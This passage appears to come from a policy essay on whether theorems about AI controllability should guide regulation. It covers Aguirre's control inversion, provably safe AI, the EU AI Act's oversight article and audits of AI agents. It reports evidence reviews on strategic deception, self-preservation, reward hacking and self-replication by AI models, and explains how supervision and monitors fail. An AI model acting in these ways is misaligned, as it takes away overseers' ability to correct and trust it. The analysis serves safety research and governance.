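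HorizonOmega also announced two forthcoming papers, one by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron on control limits and one by Richard Everheart on a logical framework. Neither appears to have been published by early December 2026. A month after the workshop, Sandberg discussed the tension between technology and the biosphere in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), and ended with the difficulties of designing reliable AI systems.

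### What a finished proof would contain

Some theorems about self-modifying AI are stated in standard notation. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) writes each change of an agent's substrate as an explicit rule, in which the next substrate depends on the current one and other stated inputs, and proves how such changes affect the agent's ability to learn from examples. Moving between computers that can run the same programs does not change what the agent can learn in principle, but moving to a machine with a fixed, finite memory can make a learnable task unlearnable. These results concern learning rather than effects on the environment, so they neither support nor refute Landry and Ellen. However, readers can identify their assumptions and check whether the conclusions follow.

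A proof of step 5 would first need a comparable model of the machinery, specifying how components change and multiply, how they affect the conditions people need, and which signals reach the control system. The model would have to include machinery with fixed checkers, energy limits and repaired safeguards, or the theorem would have to explicitly exclude such machinery.

The proof would then need an upper bound on correction that holds for every control system the model allows. In the simple equation above, this is a maximum value of c. The five limits in Ellen's list might help establish it, but each would have to be quantified. The proof would also need a lower bound on g, the rate at which harmful components multiply. Evolutionary theory alone cannot give this bound, because g depends on how the machinery copies itself and how much its components compete.

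The theorem would be that g(1 − c) is greater than 1 even for the best possible control system, so harm reaches a lethal level within a stated time. That time would have to be centuries at most for the conclusion to matter in practice. The inequality might hold only for machinery that changes faster than a certain speed. The theorem would then set a speed limit for self-sustaining AI, below which it could still be safe.

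## What the theorems can and cannot tell those who govern AI

Even if somebody proved such a speed limit for self-sustaining AI, a government would still have to find out whether a given system exceeds it, how much harm would follow and whether a ban would work. The other theorems leave similar questions open. Most of them rule out a guarantee by showing that no controller, algorithm or proof of a certain kind succeeds in every case the theorem covers. But people who govern AI usually want to know whether the risk from one particular system is low enough to accept.

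### Guarantees and acceptable risk

Regulators of other dangerous technologies do not ask for proof of perfect safety. In Europe and the United States, the makers of a large aircraft must show that any system failure that would cause a catastrophic crash is "extremely improbable", which the regulators' guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. The regulators based that number on accident rates, not on a theorem. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. Nuclear regulators use similar but less strict benchmarks for how often a reactor core may be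 damaged.

A worst-case theorem cannot show whether a system meets such a target, because it does not depend on how often a disturbance occurs. It can still be decisive when it applies to the arrangement a regulator is considering. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) write that one of the main ways supervision fails is that harm occurs before a person can understand it and react. A car's fuel injection is too fast for anyone to supervise, so a law requiring a human to approve each injection would achieve nothing, however well the human was trained.

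Numerical safety targets are hard to check, and harder for AI than for aircraft. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without one, or more than 340,000 years. They avoid this by calculating a system's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. But software does not wear out, and every copy contains the same mistakes, so aviation regulators set no failure probability for software and instead prescribe how strictly its developers must specify, review and test it. AI models pose the same problem, made harder because nobody wrote their behaviour line by line. A government could set such a target for AI, but at present nobody could check whether a model meets it.

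### The case for not building superintelligence

Yampolskiy thinks no such target would be good enough. He accepts that people can make AI safer, but not 100% safe, and argues that where human existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". He believes every security system eventually fails. He also points out that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, but that nobody has done this for the control of AI.

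Going from "no guarantee" to "do not build" assumes that only a guarantee is acceptable. That is a value judgement that no theorem supports, and taken literally it would forbid anything with the slightest chance of ending humanity. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that the acceptable risk should shrink as the possible harm grows. A one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, not counting future generations. The limit on risk from superintelligence should therefore be very strict, but it would not have to be zero.

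Yampolskiy's view of the burden of proof also does not depend on an impossibility theorem. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator before the aircraft carries passengers, and nobody has to prove that it will crash. If the same rule applied to superintelligence, developers could not build it until they showed that it met a strict target, which they cannot do today.

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's observation that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who thinks a proof of impossibility would help people agree not to build dangerous AI, since nobody wants an AI with the wrong goals. A proof could only have this effect if governments believed that it applied to real systems. A reluctant government could easily justify ignoring a proof that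 rested on a disputed model of AI.

Landry and Ellen recommend the same policy because they claim that correction cannot keep up with selection among a machine's parts. A forum post on their side of the debate, *designing for perpetual control*, compares hoping to control fully autonomous AI with hoping to escape the heat death of the universe. On this view, it would be reckless to stake humanity on a "shred of hope" that a fundamental law turns out to be false. But physicists have tested the laws of thermodynamics for more than 150 years, and nobody has yet derived the inequality on which Landry and Ellen's argument depends. They may be right, and that is a reason for caution, but a much weaker one than a law of nature would be.

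*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) relies less on theorems. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, argues that superintelligent AI would absorb power from the people who built it. He asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose fast-growing company runs fifty times as fast as she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. An hour's meeting with her takes more than two days of company time. In *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark (2025), who works at the AI company Anthropic, describes what happens next. The well-meaning employees cannot wait for her, so they find bureaucratic ways round her until the company runs itself. Clark finds this quite persuasive.

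The analogy is a case of harmful delay, and the same analysis applies. How much control the executive loses depends on how far things can go wrong before her next decision. She could set a spending limit in advance and have the bank enforce it, and the limit would work at the company's speed while she slept. Aguirre replies first that control is adversarial, so a faster and more strategic opponent would defeat any limit she set. The analogy does not support this, because employees rarely outwit the bank. His second reply is that a company that waits for its executive loses business to companies that do not, so she comes under pressure to lift the limits herself. This reply is stronger because people can lose control by giving up limits that would have worked, even if control is possible.

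Aguirre also sets a demanding standard for meaningful human control, which requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Keeping a plant within safe limits requires less. The monitor beside the water tank works even though nobody understands the program it restrains. A proof that people could never understand a superintelligence would therefore show that they lack control in Aguirre's sense, but not that they are unable to prevent it from doing harm.

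Aguirre makes his policy recommendations in a longer essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), rather than in *Control Inversion*. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he proposes that society "close the Gates" to uncontrollable AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and build many other kinds. He says present systems may be highly capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. In *Control Inversion*, he grants that a technical route to controlled superintelligence might exist, through formally verified systems that developers extend slowly and with extreme care, but he thinks taking it would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

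### Building only what can be verified

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made that route their main proposal in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. They want powerful AI to run only on hardware and software that provably meets requirements written by people. A neural network could still learn how to do a task, but other tools would turn what it had learned into ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets the requirements.

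A year later David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes a more general scheme with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some bound.

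The undecidability theorems do not rule out this proposal. As the Cambridge reply to the containment theorem pointed out, developers can choose a program they are able to prove safe, rather than having to judge every program. Because the proposal allows for probabilities, it could also in principle produce the kind of number that aviation regulators use.

The main criticism concerns the world model and the specification. Yampolskiy collects several versions of it. David Jilk notes that no complete physical model links an agent's actions to their results in the world. Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who want to verify AI, concede that it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that a model must include. Manheim and Homewood add that programmed limits can replace human supervision only if engineers have formalised every relevant system and scenario. Engineers do this routinely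 for fuel injectors, but Manheim and Homewood think it impossible where the context keeps changing or nothing limits what the AI may do, at least until someone develops reliable world models like those Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was just as great an obstacle. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein finished verifying seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years. AI is now removing this obstacle. AI systems solved most of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems that year with proofs that a computer could check, and by autumn 2026 they were producing such proofs of new results in research mathematics.

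Machine-checked proofs suit the purpose well because nobody has to trust the AI that writes them. A small, fixed program checks every step, and even a deceptive AI could not get a false theorem past a correct checker. If proofs become easy to produce, people could therefore routinely demand them for important software, including software written by AI. Proofs could also help where people make poor supervisors. Manheim and Homewood give the example of language models that change the code of complex systems. Watching them in real time is pointless because even the developers often do not understand the effects of a change, but a formal guarantee can cover what a human reviewer would miss.

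The checker does not check whether the theorem is the one people need. For the tank with the larger drain, an AI could correctly prove that the water stays between levels 1 and 3 for every inflow of up to 2 units. If the pipe can deliver 3 units, the tank can still overflow, even though the proof is correct. Similarly, in 2018 researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on real processors that leaked data in ways the usual mathematical models of a processor left out. AI may help to find such gaps, but a person who accepts its world model without a proof depends on the AI after all.

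The properties one would like to prove about a large neural network are also hard to state. Nobody has a formal definition of "does not deceive its user" that a verifier could apply. The most concrete results so far therefore concern the parts around a model, such as McCann's component that checks each request before it takes effect. If a system can act only through a verified component of this kind, it is too pessimistic to say, as Klein did in a remark Yampolskiy quotes, that nobody can verify the safety of a system that may do something truly unexpected.

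Yampolskiy reproduces another objection, that even a successful proof covers only one program. Anyone who obtains a verified AI can remove its protections and distribute the result, and somebody else may independently develop an AI that never had any. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to build chips that run only code with the required proof. That would help only if governments could ensure that nobody ran powerful AI on other chips, which would require inspection and diplomacy.

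### Judging particular systems by evidence

The remaining position is that the theorems settle little by themselves, and that governments should decide on evidence about particular systems. Manheim and Homewood take roughly this approach. They do not think supervision is always possible, and they advise against relying on it for many future autonomous systems. But they expect each system's developer to make a case that its supervision is sufficient for the risks. As a simple measure, they suggest multiplying the share of cases supervision covers, the share of failures it detects and the share of detected failures that somebody corrects. If each is 90%, supervision leads to the correction of only about 73% of failures.

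*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the quality of 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could lead to a loss of control. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use.

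Uuk and colleagues judged six of the properties "weakly plausible", including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with several independent demonstrations, but it remains unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or following patterns that the artificial set-up invited. They called AI's ability to copy itself without help "speculative" because two studies of it gave conflicting results. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, "weakly implausible", but more generous scoring would have reversed that rating. Overall, they found loss of control "weakly plausible".

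These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. The tested models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones had overtaken them before the review appeared in October 2026. Uuk and colleagues stress that their findings do not refute the theoretical arguments, which may concern capabilities these models lacked.

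There may be no responsible way to get better evidence about the worst outcomes. The most realistic test of whether an AI can spread across the internet would be to let it try. Aviation regulators learn from crashes, but people may be unable to detect or recover from the most serious losses of control. Evidence about particular systems is therefore a good basis for decisions about failures that people can survive and study. When people might not recover from a first failure, a government has to decide how to act while the evidence is still weak, and it cannot derive that decision from experiments or theorems. Uuk and colleagues recommend steady investment in better testing and warn against both dismissing the risk and reacting with short-term alarm.

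### What control and oversight mean in governance

Each of these positions depends on what people mean by control. Manheim and Homewood found that regulations and standards use "control" and "oversight" inconsistently, often interchangeably. They define control as operational measures, taken before or during a system's use, that prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to management and governance, and it detects failures, repairs the damage or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. For example, sandboxing a program is control, while reviewing last month's errors is oversight. Oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to control, as when an alarm prompts an operator to intervene.

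The same arrangement can count as oversight or control, depending on the system boundary. In Manheim and Homewood's example, an automated factory line makes products and a human inspector rejects the faulty ones. The inspector provides oversight from outside if the system is the line alone, but is part of the system's control if the system includes both. Managers may choose either description, but Manheim and Homewood want them to state which risk the inspector addresses and how the inspection could fail.

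They are particularly critical of the phrase "human in the loop". A person whose job is to approve decisions that a machine has already made may only appear to supervise it. The supervisor has to understand the system, notice failures and have time to act. These conditions can stop being met when the machine is used differently, even if the machine itself stays the same. For example, a self-driving car may rely on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, but its owner may then start using it to send children to school alone, and they cannot take over.

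The term "loss of control" is no clearer. Uuk and colleagues use it for a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. They base this definition on Yampolskiy's types of control, leaving out the explicit and delegated ones. They study only AI that seeks power and resists correction, not the passive loss of control in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI until nobody can follow those decisions.

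Chin and colleagues define control in terms of people's ability to set and reach goals. They list four requirements for it: setting and revising goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subordinate goals that fit the main one. People can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it. If AI disrupted the food supply, people would have lost control over something vital even if every AI system obeyed its operator. They could also keep control of what matters to them without directly controlling every AI. Control also depends on whose goals we consider. A company may have its AI agents fully under control while its customers lose control of their own affairs.

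A regulator who adopts the developers' point of view will measure whether models obey. One who follows Chin and colleagues will also measure whether hospitals, courts and food suppliers still work as people want. A proof that an AI's developers cannot steer it would not settle whether those institutions still work that way.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight mainly in Article 14, which applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

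- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

In control theory terms, these provisions require observations, actions and a safe state that the controller can reach. The last requirement matters because stopping a system does not always make it safe, as the autopilot example showed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar problem for institutions, which may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services going without it.

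Article 14 uses terms of degree, "minimise" and "proportionate", and does not require a guarantee, so a theorem that rules out certainty does not make the article impossible to obey. The article also does not require a human to approve every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses can provide effective control, as long as people can still restrain the system when conditions change.

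Manheim and Homewood criticise the Act for assuming, without evidence, that oversight is effective, and for not defining its requirements clearly. Standards bodies have to fill the gap. The legal scholar Riikka Koulu, whom they cite, has warned that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell".

The article was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A different part of the EU's rules, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, helps developers of the most capable models comply with the Act. It lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that they must assess.

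### Can a single audit oversee agents that keep acting?

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) draws a conclusion about oversight directly from a theorem, Ashby's law of requisite variety. It argues that an audit at a single moment is the wrong kind of instrument to use as the only oversight of a group of AI agents that choose their own course of action, because the audit acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour.

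The claim is too loose to prove as stated, but a small example can make it exact. A company has an AI agent that orders supplies on behalf of a manager, whose authority to buy can change from day to day.

| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| Plant | The agent and the ordering system |
| Goal | Each day, the agent places an order if the manager's authority is valid, and places none if it is not |
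| System boundary | The register of valid authorities is outside, and the agent cannot read it |
| Disturbance | Each day, the company may withdraw or restore the authority |
| Permitted controllers | An auditor who inspects everything on one day and leaves fixed instructions for all later days |
| Standard of success | No mistake, whatever the company does |

If the auditor's instruction for the first day is to order, the company can withdraw the authority that day. If the instruction is not to order, the company can leave the authority valid. Any set of instructions can therefore fail on the first day, so no single audit is enough under these assumptions.

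Ashby's law applies to the example too. Over ten days, the authority can follow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Under any fixed instructions, each pattern leads to a different series of correct and wrong decisions, so the condition of the law holds, and avoiding all mistakes would take at least 1,024 sets of instructions. An auditor who had all 1,024 sets would have enough variety but would still fail, because the auditor must choose one before knowing the pattern. A clerk who checks the register every morning needs only two responses, "order" and "do not order".

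The result also depends on every row of the table. If the goal is only to prevent unauthorised orders, the auditor can forbid all orders, and one audit is enough. If the agent can read the register, the auditor needs to confirm only once that the agent always checks it and that nobody can alter the program. Some would then call the automatic check a second form of oversight, and others part of the plant. If the company accepts occasional mistakes and the authority is invalid on one day in a hundred, the instruction "always order" leads to between three and four wrong orders a year, which the company may or may not find tolerable.

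Janssen specifies no such model. He does not list the disturbances, count the auditor's responses or check that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. He therefore calls his use of Ashby's law "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". In a register of 33 claims at the end of the report, he grades this one C, meaning a defensible inference that others may contest. He limits it to audits that are the sole mechanism and to quantities that depend on what happens while the agents run, and his main thesis does not depend on it.

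That thesis concerns what a record can establish, and the argument for it is much closer to a proof. Suppose a log shows that the agent placed an order at 10:14 and that the system permitted it. The entry would be the same whether the manager's authority was valid at 10:14 or had expired at 10:00, so no procedure can determine from the log which was the case, even if the log is tamper-proof. To settle such a question, a record must identify events by their legal category and include the relevant relation, which here is the period for which the authority was valid. Janssen concludes that a company could keep the logs required by Article 12 of the Act and still be unable to show that oversight under Article 14 was possible. He has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer such questions from different kinds of record, but has not reported results.

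Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, repeat the claim about audits without Janssen's caveat. They also give August 2026 as the date from which Article 14 applies, although their paper appeared after the postponement. They go further than Janssen by turning Ashby's law into a test for certifying human oversight. The test requires the variety of the human supervisors, multiplied by a gain from their tools, to be at least as great as the peak variety of the agents' behaviour.

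This test can be wrong in both directions. The purchasing agent could word its orders in billions of ways, yet the clerk with two responses prevents every unauthorised one. A large team with excellent tools would have ample variety, but would still let unauthorised orders through if its copy of the register were a week old. Telukunta and colleagues could define the gain to count all the behaviour a single response can deal with. But to calculate it, somebody would first have to set out the goal, the disturbances and the effect of each response, as in Ashby's original table.
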